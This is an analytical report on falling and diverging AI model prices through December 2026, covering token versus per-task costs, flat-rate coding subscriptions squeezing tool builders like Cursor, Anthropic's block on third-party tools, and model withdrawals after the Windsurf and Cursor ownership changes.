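Measuring a price decline over several years requires a fixed level of quality, because the models on sale keep changing. Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* used the level of GPT-3.5, the generation of OpenAI models behind the first ChatGPT. That level was a score of 64.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The cheapest model that reached it cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, when the cheapest was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B. The price fell by a factor of about 286 in 23 months, equivalent to a factor of roughly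 19 per year.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, applied the same method to more tests and more levels of quality. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), it found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The steepest declines came from short data series that began in 2024, and Epoch was less confident that those declines would last.

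Gundlach and colleagues (November 2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a much slower fall, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They measured the cost of running a whole test, which depends on the number of tokens a model uses as well as the price of each one. Newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so the cost of a test falls more slowly than token prices. The cost of running the strongest models available at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because these models were getting larger and reasoning for longer.

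These findings are consistent because they describe different customers. Builders whose products needed only GPT-3.5's quality saw their costs fall sharply, while those that always used the strongest model saw their bills grow, even in years when token prices fell. The 286-fold figure is often quoted as the fall in the price of AI, but it applies only to the first group, and only if they move to the cheapest model each time, which many don't.

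The number of tokens a model needs now matters at least as much as the price per token. DeepSeek's October update of V4.1 Flash left its rates unchanged, but the average cost of a task in DeepSWE, a software engineering test, fell from about 3.3 yuan to 1.3, according to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek 新模型更便宜*. The new version finished the same work with shorter outputs.

In November, OpenAI made the larger claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at about 5% of Fable's estimated cost per task, although the two models have the same standard price per token. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explained that OpenAI ran Astra one notch below its maximum reasoning setting and compared it with Fable at maximum. Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's 113, because the leaderboard had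 excluded nine that a fallback model had answered. Maximum settings often use many more tokens for a small gain, so a fairer comparison would probably narrow the cost gap. Infobae pointed out that OpenAI chose and published all the figures, and that the announcement contained no independent measurements. Even so, two models with identical token prices could plausibly differ several times over in cost per finished task.

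### Prices in December 2026

The table shows the latest standard price found for each model and the cost of the same task, with 20,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens.

| Model | Input per million | Output per million | The task | Date of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $0.32 | November |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $0.32 | November |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 | $20 | $0.16 | Announced for 1 December |
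| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.08 | November |
| Grok 4.6 | $2 | $6 | $0.064 | August |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | $3.75 | $0.03 | November |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open), off-peak | $0.66 | $1.98 | $0.021 | September |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open), off-peak | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.0054 | October |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.004 | November |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open), on OpenRouter | $0.045 | $0.27 | $0.002 | 4 December |

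*SpaceX is quietly assembling the whole AI stack* (Banks, 2026) gives the Grok price, and Financial Express' *Gemini 4 Carbon vs Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives the Gemini 3.8 Flash price. Companies split text into tokens differently, so a report that takes 20,000 tokens on one model may take more or fewer on another. The models also differ greatly in what they can do. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic reserves for vetted customers, costs the same per token as Fable 5.2.

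Google sold Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 and $10 until the end of November, the same price as GPT-6.2 Sol. EconoTimes' *Google Sets Gemini 4 Carbon API Rates at $4 and $20* (2026) reported the doubling from 1 December, which Google had announced on 10 November. During the introductory period, Carbon's cached input cost 95% less than its ordinary input, according to Business Today's *Google Gemini 4 Carbon now available* (2026). An introductory price draws in builders who then have to rework and retest their products to leave, though Carbon's builders knew the later price from the start.

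Competition from open-weight models now affects a closed provider's prices at the bottom of the table. GPT-6 Luna costs less than DeepSeek's off-peak price for V4.1 Flash, though the hosts on OpenRouter were cheaper still on some days. OpenAI can charge little for a small model, and has good reason to, because customers with simple work could otherwise download a substitute. The pressure weakens quickly higher in the table, where Fable 5.2 and Astra cost about 60 times as much for this task as V4.1 Flash.

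### Whether competition reaches the strongest models

Anthropic cut the price of its top public model from $10 and $50 to $8 and $40 on 9 November 2026, when it replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). OpenAI made the same cut eight days later with GPT-6.2 Astra. This suggests that the two companies watch each other's prices, though they may have arrived at the same ones independently. A 20% cut is small, however, in a market where the price of a fixed level of quality falls at least fivefold in a year.

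Prices for the most capable models have both fallen and risen since 2023. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023, $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5 in August 2025, and $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The task in the table would have cost 6.5 cents on GPT-5, about a fifth of its cost on GPT-6.2 Astra. Newer flagships do harder work, so customers may well be getting more for their money. But a builder whose competitors offer the best model available has to offer it too, and pay the higher price.

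Builders put up with this because the token bill is often a small part of what an answer costs them:

Cost of a usable answer = (token cost + checking cost) ÷ share of answers that are usable

Suppose a lawyer spends $5 of her time checking each summary, and that 60% of V4.1 Flash's summaries and 80% of Astra's are usable (both percentages are invented). Each usable summary then costs $8.34 with Flash and $6.65 with Astra, although Astra's tokens cost 60 times as much. Where checking costs almost nothing, as when a computer can test the result automatically, Flash is much cheaper, at about one cent per usable result against 40 for Astra. Unreliable answers are a real problem with cheap models. Tom's Hardware reported that the October version of V4.1 Flash ranked among the lowest on a test of whether models admit what they don't know, because it tends to answer even when it doesn't know.

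Data on what customers do is scarcer than price lists. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied traffic on OpenRouter and found that new models gained users fast, then levelled off within weeks. Some releases mainly took users from existing models, while others mainly brought in new use. Many applications used several models at once. Fradkin concluded that the models differ enough for providers to keep some pricing power even when new rivals arrive quickly. Using several models can look like evidence of easy switching, but his result suggests another reason for it. A builder may use one model for code and another for conversation because neither does both well, and such a builder cannot easily threaten to leave either provider.

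Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and colleagues combined OpenRouter's records with data from Microsoft's Azure in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025). They found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured intelligence, and that the gap had persisted. Customers who cared only about price and test scores would have closed the gap by switching, so many evidently also value reliability, speed, familiar contracts or abilities that the tests miss.

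They also made a preliminary estimate of how use responds to price in the short run. The elasticity was just above one, meaning that a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10%. A provider that cuts its price therefore takes in about the same revenue and has more requests to serve. The textbook rule for a seller with one product is

(price − running cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ elasticity

With an elasticity of 1.1, the most profitable price would be eleven times the running cost. This is an upper limit on what a provider might be tempted to charge, not an estimate of real markups. Customers respond more strongly to price when they have months to rebuild their software, and a provider that wants to keep them for the long term will charge less than this. But OpenRouter's users have chosen a service built for switching, so builders who buy directly from a provider may respond even less than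 they do. Providers keep their costs private, so the markup on a model like Astra is unknown outside the company.

Competition near the top is clearest in the prices of models one step below it, which rivals have helped to set. According to Banks, in August 2026 Grok 4.6, from SpaceX's AI division, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index, a widely used combination of tests. Grok cost $2 and $6, and Sol cost $5 and $30. OpenAI later sold GPT-5.6 Sol at a promotional $4 and $20, and by November its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, cost $2 and $10. OpenAI says this newer model comes within half a point of Astra on one coding test at about a fifth of the cost per task.

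## Coding tools whose model supplier sells a rival product

A tool builder pays list price for its tokens, less any discount it negotiates, while a developer who subscribes to the provider's own product pays a flat monthly fee. The difference matters most for coding agents, programs that write, run and correct code on their own, because agents can use up to 1,000 times as many tokens as an ordinary question, according to TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000*.

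Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, grew quickly by selling programmers access to other companies' models. In 2025 it bought models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. That February, Anthropic released its own coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI followed with Codex. Both companies included their agents in monthly subscriptions and were now selling to the same developers as Cursor.

Asplund, in *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, gives estimates of annualised revenue, which is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve:

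| Product | Annualised revenue | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | $100 million | End of 2024 |
| Cursor | $1.2 billion | End of 2025 |
| Codex | $1 billion | January 2026 |
| Claude Code | $2.5 billion | February 2026 |
| Cursor | $4 billion | Mid-2026 |

Claude Code overtook Cursor in late 2025, yet Cursor's revenue more than tripled over the following months. Many developers evidently still wanted a tool that didn't belong to a model provider. But Asplund puts Cursor's gross margin at about minus 20%, so it spent roughly $1.20 on serving customers for every dollar they paid. On annual revenue of $4 billion, that is a loss of about $800 million before research and sales costs. Start-ups often sell below cost to grow, so the loss doesn't prove that Cursor's suppliers were squeezing it.

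### Cursor stops counting requests

Cursor's $20 Pro plan used to include 500 fast responses a month from the strongest models and unlimited slower ones after that, according to FinTech Weekly's *Cursor Faces Backlash Over Pro Plan Pricing Shift*. A response from one of Anthropic's Sonnet models counted as two. On 16 June 2025 Cursor replaced the 500 responses with $20 worth of tokens at API prices. Subscribers could buy more at cost and had unlimited use of Auto, a setting in which Cursor picks the model.

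Many subscribers took "unlimited" to cover every model and were surprised by extra charges. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, apologised on 4 July and offered refunds. Truell (2025) explained in *Clarifying our pricing* that newer models worked on longer tasks and used more tokens per request, so the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones.

By his figures, the old plan had left the company exposed to high model costs. He estimated that $20 paid for about 225 requests of median length to Claude Sonnet 4, or roughly nine cents each. The old allowance of 250 Sonnet requests would have cost about $22 at list price, slightly more than the subscription. A subscriber whose requests each cost ten times the median could have used about $220 worth.

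The new plan limited these losses, but Cursor could earn little from the strongest models because it sold extra use at cost. Cursor also introduced a $200 Ultra plan with "20x more usage than Pro", as Willison noted in *Cursor*, which would be $400 worth of tokens given Pro's $20. Presumably Cursor either paid less than list price or expected most Ultra subscribers to use much less than their allowance. It said in a forum post, *Clarifying June 16 Pro Changes*, that it had worked with the model providers to guarantee the $20 minimum on Pro, but it didn't disclose the terms.

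### One heavy user, two prices

Suppose a developer runs a coding agent on GPT-6.2 Astra for most of the working month. The agent reads 20 million fresh input tokens, rereads 180 million cached ones and writes 5 million. At the list prices in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the month costs:

20 × $8 + 180 × $0.40 + 5 × $40 = $160 + $72 + $200 = $432

OpenAI sells a ChatGPT subscription that includes Codex for $200 a month. Before staff costs, a builder that matched this price would lose $232 a month on the developer and would need a discount of about 54% on its tokens to break even.

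The example uses prices from November 2026, so it illustrates the squeeze but doesn't measure what Cursor faced a year earlier. It assumes that the agent uses one model at standard speed, that 90% of its input comes from the cache, and that storing text in the cache costs nothing extra. The API does charge for storage, which would raise the bill to $472 if the builder stored all the fresh input for 30 minutes. Codex doesn't, according to OpenAI's rate card for Codex. The developer in the example is also an unusually heavy user, since Codex costs about $100 to $200 per developer per month on average, according to the same rate card.

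OpenAI does not state the allowance of its $200 plan in tokens. *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* says only that the amount of work the plan covers depends on the model, the task and the settings. Outsiders have estimated allowances by using them up. *How much Codex does ChatGPT Pro include?* (FinOps LLM, 2026), published by a consultancy, measured 27 weekly allowances on the $20 Plus plan and found that, from August 2026, a full week was worth a median of $67 at API prices. The developer in the example uses about $100 worth a week, so any plan with at least one and a half times the Plus allowance would be enough.

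OpenAI advertised the $200 plan as having 20 times the Plus allowance, then halved the plan's allowance in September 2026, according to *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026). Existing subscribers could keep the old allowance until 29 October (OpenAI, *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*). Even the smaller allowance should easily cover the developer. The $100 plan, which OpenAI sold as having five times the Plus allowance, would probably cover them too, and a builder matching that price would lose $332.

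There are reasons for caution. FinOps LLM did not test the $200 plan, and it found that the weekly limit on Anthropic's "20x" plan was only 1.5 to 2 times that of the $100 plan. Megalaa and colleagues found that subscriptions weigh models and types of token differently from the price list, so a month of Astra may use up more of the allowance than its price suggests. OpenAI also planned to combine the ChatGPT and Codex allowances in December 2026. According to its *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*, OpenAI expected that most users would not have to wait for resets more often than before. It had not disclosed the size of the new allowance when Keverenge (2026) wrote *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*.

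OpenAI's cost of serving the developer is harder to know. SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Megalaa and colleagues work, ran the subscriptions up to their limits in June 2026, before OpenAI's cut. TechSpot reported that the $200 ChatGPT plan allowed up to $14,000 of use a month at API prices, and Anthropic's equivalent up to $8,000. The firm calculated that OpenAI began to lose money when a subscriber used 5.7% of the maximum, and Anthropic at about 10%. Both thresholds equal about $800 of use on a $200 plan, which implies that a provider spends about a quarter of its list price on running the model.

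If that estimate also holds for Astra, the same $200 fee gives very different results:

| Developer's monthly use at list price | Provider | Builder paying list price |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | Gains $175 | Gains $100 |
| $432 | Gains $92 | Loses $232 |
| $800 | Breaks even | Loses $600 |
| $2,000 | Loses $300 | Loses $1,800 |

When a customer's use is between $200 and $800, the provider can serve them at a profit, but the builder can serve them only at a loss. The provider's figures leave out the cost of training the model, which the builder helps cover through the token price. A builder with many light users could also cover its losses on heavy users, but heavy users have the most reason to buy a $200 plan.

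The builder can't get round the problem by buying and reselling subscriptions, because OpenAI's terms prohibit it. OpenAI's own software has also had advantages besides price. According to a June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Codex Pricing*, people who paid for Codex by the token got new models later than subscribers, and one fast model wasn't available through the API at launch, so outside tools couldn't offer it then.

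### Anthropic closes its subscriptions to other tools

OpenCode, a free coding agent that works with many providers' models, let developers log in with their flat-rate Claude subscriptions. It did this by making its requests look as if they came from Claude Code, VentureBeat reported.

On 9 January 2026 Anthropic began rejecting these requests. OpenCode, Cline, RooCode and other tools stopped working with Claude subscriptions overnight and without notice, according to one developer's account, *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*. The error message said the login was valid only for Claude Code. Anthropic also banned some users' accounts. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that an Anthropic employee later said the company had lifted all the bans it knew of. He invited the makers of outside tools to get in touch and said the supported way to connect a tool to Claude was the API.

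Anthropic then added the rule to its documentation, which said that using a subscription login "in any other product, tool, or service" broke its terms. After developers protested, the company said that nothing was changing, according to Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained*. Under the current text, subscription logins are still for "ordinary use" of Claude Code and Anthropic's other applications. Developers building products should use API keys and may not route their users' requests through subscription plans.

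Outside tools could therefore still use Claude, but at the metered price. At November's prices, the heavy user's work would cost $396 a month on Claude Fable 5.2 through the API. A developer who preferred OpenCode to Claude Code would pay nearly twice the price of a $200 subscription for the same tokens, even if OpenCode were free.

### Anthropic's reasons and the builders' complaint

Anthropic engineer Shihipar gave technical instability as the main reason for the block. Outside tools that imitate Claude Code can cause problems that Anthropic can't diagnose. But after collaborating with OpenAI, OpenCode soon released a version that worked with ChatGPT subscriptions, so a provider can evidently support outside tools on its subscriptions if it wants to.

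The economic defence is better. A flat fee makes money only if most subscribers use a small part of their allowance, and an outside agent that runs all night uses far more than a person typing questions. The cost also depends on how much input the tool reuses from the cache. If the heavy user's agent reused only 50% of its input instead of 90%, the same month's work would cost $1,040 at list price, up from $432. Anthropic can tune Claude Code to reuse as much as possible, but it doesn't control how an outside program sends its text.

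Subscriptions also use scarce computing capacity. Megalaa and colleagues estimated in October 2026 that they brought in about 10% of Anthropic's revenue but could take up more than 40% of the computing power it used to run its models. Anthropic had by then blocked outside tools for months, so most of that use presumably came through its own software. The restriction may have kept the imbalance from getting worse, but the plans were still heavily subsidised even without outside tools.

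Critics saw the block as an attack on competition. The opinion site Garry's List complained that Anthropic had stopped its most engaged customers from using their paid subscriptions as they wished, and said that Google had followed within days. The complaint is weak if it means that Anthropic owes every tool its cheapest price, since a company may reasonably offer a discount only with its own product. It is stronger if it means that the discount can steer developers away from better tools, because they may choose the provider's tool over a better one when the same model costs half as much there. A later section covers the legal tests for whether this breaks competition law.

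### How builders responded

OpenCode's switch to ChatGPT plans worked because OpenAI wanted Claude's customers. Using several providers helped Cursor less, because Anthropic and OpenAI both sold their own agents for flat fees. Competition between the two can also increase the pressure on companies that build on their models. Megalaa and colleagues credit part of Codex's growth to OpenAI's habit of resetting subscribers' limits early. They say the goodwill this earned OpenAI forced Anthropic to drop planned cuts to its own plans several times. Subscribers got larger allowances for the same fee, and a builder paying by the token had to compete with those plans.

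Some builders moved to cheaper models instead. TechSpot reported that Flo Crivello, the head of the AI assistant company Lindy, said the company had moved all its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek V4 and saved millions of dollars. That works when the cheaper model is good enough. A coding tool has less freedom to switch if its customers ask for the strongest model by name. Cursor's Auto setting addresses this by letting the company choose the model for customers who don't mind which one they get.

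Charging for use, as Cursor did in 2025, protects a builder from losses on its heaviest customers but gives them a reason to switch to a flat-rate rival. The rivals have since partly adopted metering. Under its rate card, OpenAI charges large organisations on flexible plans for Codex in credits, a prepaid unit. On Astra, a million tokens cost 200 credits for fresh input, 10 for cached input and 1,000 for output, the same proportions as OpenAI's API prices. The heavy user would need 10,800 credits, which would cost $432 at four cents a credit. A builder selling to such organisations is therefore under much less pressure than one selling to individuals, unless OpenAI discounts the credits heavily. For individuals, OpenAI added a $100 plan in April 2026, which The Decoder's *OpenAI halves its Pro price to $100 for heavy Codex users* described as offering five times the Codex use of the $20 plan.

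The most expensive response was to stop buying tokens. Asplund reports that Cursor already ran some models of its own, and that after Claude Code overtook it in revenue, it declared a state of emergency and made training its own model a priority. Its coding model is called Composer. A builder that runs its own model pays the running cost instead of the list price. If the running cost is a quarter of the list price, as estimated earlier, and the model is as expensive to run as Astra, the heavy user would cost about $108 a month instead of $432. The builder also decides when its customers receive a new version.

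A toolmaker that trains its own model has to pay for the training and find the chips. Cursor had unusually good records of how programmers edit code and which suggestions they accept, which are useful for training, but it lacked computing power on its suppliers' scale. In April 2026 it made a deal with SpaceX, which owns xAI, that gave Cursor access to large computing clusters and gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. SpaceX used that right in June, which made Cursor part of a company that competes with OpenAI and Anthropic to build the strongest models.

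## Windsurf and Cursor: withdrawing models after a change of owner

When SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic were selling models to a company owned by a competitor. Anthropic had faced the same prospect a year earlier with Windsurf, another code editor that offered several companies' models. Acting on news reports about a sale, it cut off most of Windsurf's access to its models within days. OpenAI waited until SpaceX had completed its purchase of Cursor, gave two and a half months' notice that it would withdraw its models, and then reversed the decision.

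### Windsurf loses Claude

Windsurf's annual revenue reached $100 million in April 2025, according to Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025). That spring, news reports said that OpenAI was buying the company for about $3 billion. Windsurf could not offer Anthropic's Claude 4 models on the day they were released in May, although Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Cognition's coding agent Devin could.

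In early June, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic also withdrew nearly all the capacity that Windsurf bought directly for the older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which Windsurf wrote at the time. Windsurf could still buy some Claude capacity from other companies that host the models, but not enough for its users.

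Windsurf rationed its remaining Claude capacity. Free and trial users lost direct access to the Claude 3 models, and paying users faced possible shortages. Windsurf also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the editor by a quarter to draw people towards it. Users could still get Claude by opening an account with Anthropic, entering their own key in the editor and paying Anthropic for the tokens, but they complained that this was more expensive and more complicated. Varun Mohan, Windsurf's chief executive, soon said he believed the company had found enough capacity elsewhere for the near term, according to The Mainstream's *Windsurf CEO Blasts Anthropic for Cutting Claude 3 Access* (2025).

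Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that the reports of OpenAI's purchase were the main reason Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting partners.

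The shortage explains why Anthropic had to turn some customers away, but not why it chose Windsurf, which had offered to pay for the capacity. Competition with Claude Code doesn't explain the choice either, since Cursor competed with it on a larger scale and kept its access. The best explanation is Windsurf's expected new owner, as Kaplan said.

But OpenAI never bought Windsurf. Cognition did, and from 16 July 2025 all of Windsurf's paying users could use Claude Sonnet 4 directly again, after about six weeks of reduced supply because of the proposed sale to OpenAI. Anthropic already supplied Cognition with Claude for Devin, so it had no reason to object to the new owner.

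### OpenAI gives notice to Cursor

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor took effect on 14 August 2026, according to Verdict (2026). If SpaceX had decided not to buy Cursor, it would have owed $10 billion for their joint work, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. SpaceX also owned xAI, the maker of Grok, and X, formerly Twitter.

On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide any new models in the meantime, including GPT-6 Astra, which came out days later. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk's takeover, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken OpenAI's terms (the next section covers what xAI did). OpenAI also said that Astra's capabilities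 gave it a new level of responsibility for how customers used the model.

Musk and OpenAI had been in court that year over his $150 billion lawsuit, which a jury found he had filed too late. Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that Musk responded to the notice by saying he "couldn't care less," while Cursor's Michael Truell said he was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter.

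On 12 November OpenAI extended the supply without setting a new date, Clubic reported. SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build at the end of November. On 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the editor and adds the GPT-6 family, including Astra. According to Reuters (2026), the agreement strengthens protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, and neither company disclosed the financial terms.

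| | Windsurf, 2025 | Cursor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier that withdrew | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Expected or actual owner | OpenAI (reported, never completed) | SpaceX (completed 14 August) |
| Notice | Less than a week | 76 days |
| Existing models | Most direct supply cut | Supply continued throughout |
| New models | Withheld from launch | Withheld until December |
| Own keys | Allowed | Allowed |
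| Outcome | Direct access to Sonnet 4 from 16 July | New agreement on 2 December |

### How the contract worked

A company that is bought whole usually keeps its contracts, so SpaceX would have acquired Cursor's supply of OpenAI models along with its staff and software. A change-of-control clause prevents this by letting the supplier end the contract if the customer gets a new owner. Suppliers ask for such clauses because they choose customers partly for who runs them, and a sale can change that.

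OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time after a change of owner to stop supplying its models. Neither company has published the contract, but the limit was most likely 90 days. The shutoff date, 12 November, fell exactly 90 days after SpaceX completed the purchase, and OpenAI said it had set the cancellation for the latest date it could.

If so, OpenAI had to act by then or stay bound to a customer it said it didn't trust. Giving notice in August preserved its right to cancel while the companies talked. The extension in November would then have needed some agreement with SpaceX, since OpenAI would otherwise have risked losing that right.

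A notice clause like this protects only what the contract already covers. Cursor kept the existing models for the whole notice period but got no new ones, so the contract evidently didn't guarantee new models, or OpenAI was prepared to argue that it didn't. A coding tool with only older models loses value quickly when competitors have the latest, so OpenAI could hurt Cursor well before the shutoff date.

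Anthropic probably didn't rely on a change-of-control clause against Windsurf, because control had not changed. A provider that can reduce a customer's capacity or decline to renew it at short notice doesn't need such a clause. The clause in Cursor's contract may have helped Cursor because it came with a fixed timetable, whereas Windsurf had less than a week to find other suppliers.

OpenAI said it typically relies on custom contracts with large partners to ensure they follow its terms and that safety measures work at scale. An editor like Cursor sends many developers' requests through its own account, so OpenAI depends on it to identify them and act against abuse. The standard terms, written for a company using the API for its own product, don't cover all of this.

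Outputs are harder to control than access. A contract can forbid a customer to train a competing model on OpenAI's answers, but the customer receives those answers in software it runs. If SpaceX had used the answers to train Grok, the evidence would have been on SpaceX's computers. OpenAI could have looked for suspicious patterns in the requests, but ordinary coding work would look much the same whether or not someone was saving the answers.

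Cursor's traffic would be good training material, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), a market analyst's commentary. The traffic is plentiful and orderly, and it covers writing, reviewing and debugging code. IDC also noted that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models. The concern was about the new owner's other business.

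Letting developers bring their own keys would have removed only part of this risk. Each developer would have had a direct contract with OpenAI, which would have made misuse easier to trace to an account. But the answers would still have appeared inside SpaceX's editor. The main gain for OpenAI would probably have been lower volume, because many developers wouldn't have bothered to set up a key.

### How much Cursor depended on OpenAI

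Truell said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of Cursor's user traffic (Channel Insider, *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*, 2026). Cursor also offered models from Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, and had worked with SpaceX on Grok 4.5, released in July.

The sums were modest for both sides. Asplund's estimates imply that Cursor was spending about $4.8 billion a year on serving customers. If OpenAI received 5% of that, it earned about $240 million a year from Cursor. The true figure could be quite different, because Cursor spends part of that $4.8 billion running its own models and an expensive model can account for a larger share of spending than of traffic.

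Truell had reason to make the loss sound small, and he gave the figure before Astra's release. A share of past traffic also doesn't measure what Cursor lost by not having Astra. Some developers choose an editor because it offers every leading model, even if they use one of them only occasionally, and a missing model could send them to a competitor. Truell himself didn't treat the matter as trivial, saying that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business."

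### Why Anthropic stayed

Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said Anthropic planned to provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Kaplan's reasoning in 2025 suggested that Anthropic might leave as well, because SpaceX was a direct competitor and, unlike OpenAI in the Windsurf case, owned the editor.

One difference is that Anthropic had become a very large customer of SpaceX. In spring 2026 Anthropic was so short of computing power that it had imposed tight limits on developers, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). In May Anthropic announced it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of power. The same day it doubled the five-hour usage limits for Claude Code on its paid plans and raised the API limits for its Opus models.

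When SpaceX filed to sell shares to the public, it disclosed that Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months (quoted in Willison, 2026). The payments would total nearly $45 billion, but either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, so the firm commitment at any time is about $3.75 billion.

IDC suggested that access to this computing power may explain why Anthropic treated Cursor more gently than Windsurf. This is conjecture, since nobody has shown that the computing agreements mention Cursor or that SpaceX threatened to end them. The idea is plausible because SpaceX could withdraw the chips within three months, and Anthropic's larger deals would not quickly replace them all. Amazon was due to provide nearly a gigawatt by the end of 2026, but a five-gigawatt arrangement with Google and Broadcom would only start to come online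 in 2027.

SpaceX also depends on Anthropic, which pays it $15 billion a year, almost four times Cursor's estimated annual revenue. SpaceX would lose this income, as well as Anthropic's goodwill, if it ended the agreements over Cursor.

Anthropic's decision to keep supplying Cursor can be explained more simply, without linking the two deals. Cursor was one of Anthropic's biggest customers, according to Semafor, and its revenue was about 40 times what Windsurf's had been in April 2025. Leaving would have cost Anthropic a lot of money and pushed Claude's users in Cursor towards Grok. OpenAI was leaving Cursor, so Anthropic could also hope to pick up some of the work OpenAI's models had done there. The extra computing power had also removed part of the reason Kaplan gave for dropping Windsurf. All of these probably played some part, but outsiders can't tell how much each mattered. Anthropic's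 two decisions show that it has no fixed rule against supplying a competitor's subsidiary.

### Why OpenAI changed its mind

OpenAI said it was protecting its technology from a company with a record of breaking contracts. Two facts support this explanation: OpenAI withheld its newest models, which would have been the most useful for training a competitor, and the December agreement adds new protections for outputs. OpenAI also credited "important technical progress" by the two companies' teams, which suggests that at least some of the protections are technical measures and not just promises.

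OpenAI went on supplying its existing models to SpaceX for more than three months, although it says it could have stopped sooner, so it can't have thought the danger from those models was urgent. Musk's companies had the same record in December as in August. If trust was the problem, either the new protections make trust less necessary or OpenAI decided to accept the risk. The companies have not said what the protections are, so outsiders can't tell which.

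Weakening a competitor is another possible motive. IDC argued that the withdrawal would strengthen Codex by removing a leading alternative way to use OpenAI's models for coding. Codex did have Astra for about three months while Cursor had no supply of it, and the later agreement doesn't undo that advantage. But a lasting strategy of weakening Cursor seems unlikely. Cutting off 5% of Cursor's traffic could not do it much harm, and OpenAI would probably not have supplied it with the whole GPT-6 family in December if that were the aim.

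The notice may also have been a bargaining tactic. The change of owner gave OpenAI a brief opportunity to renegotiate a contract it had signed with a start-up, and the two sides were talking from the first day. OpenAI then let the deadline pass without cutting anything off, and obtained stricter terms on outputs. The safety concern may still have been sincere, since a company worried about copying would bargain for such terms.

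Other suggested reasons for settling have less evidence behind them. TechCrunch guessed that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling its shares to the public, that SpaceX wanted to keep OpenAI's models in a product that had cost it $60 billion, and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI as it does to Anthropic. Clubic, which relayed these ideas, stressed that nothing confirmed them. The first two are ordinary commercial reasons that would apply to almost any such dispute.

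OpenAI most likely wanted control over outputs and used the expiring right to cancel to get it. This explanation would be weaker if the protections turned out to be slight, or if the agreement included a large payment or a computing deal.

### What several suppliers were worth

Both builders bought from several providers, and both stayed in business. How much this helped depended on how much of their work the departing provider did, and on how readily users accepted a substitute:

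Share of use lost = provider's share of use × share of its users who won't switch

If 40% of affected users refuse to switch to another model (an invented figure), a builder loses 2% of its use when a provider with 5% of its traffic leaves, and 20% when a provider with half its traffic leaves. Cursor was in a much better position than Windsurf, which had recommended Claude to its users and had to find replacement capacity within days. A second supplier also needs spare capacity when the first one leaves, and Windsurf's other hosts did not have enough at first.

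The formula treats each loss as a separate event, but a sale can affect all of a builder's suppliers at once. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all compete with SpaceX in AI models. If Anthropic had followed OpenAI, Cursor would have lost a far more important supplier, and its users would have had fewer models to switch to. Using three providers therefore protects a builder less against a sale that makes it a competitor of all three than against a price rise at one of them.

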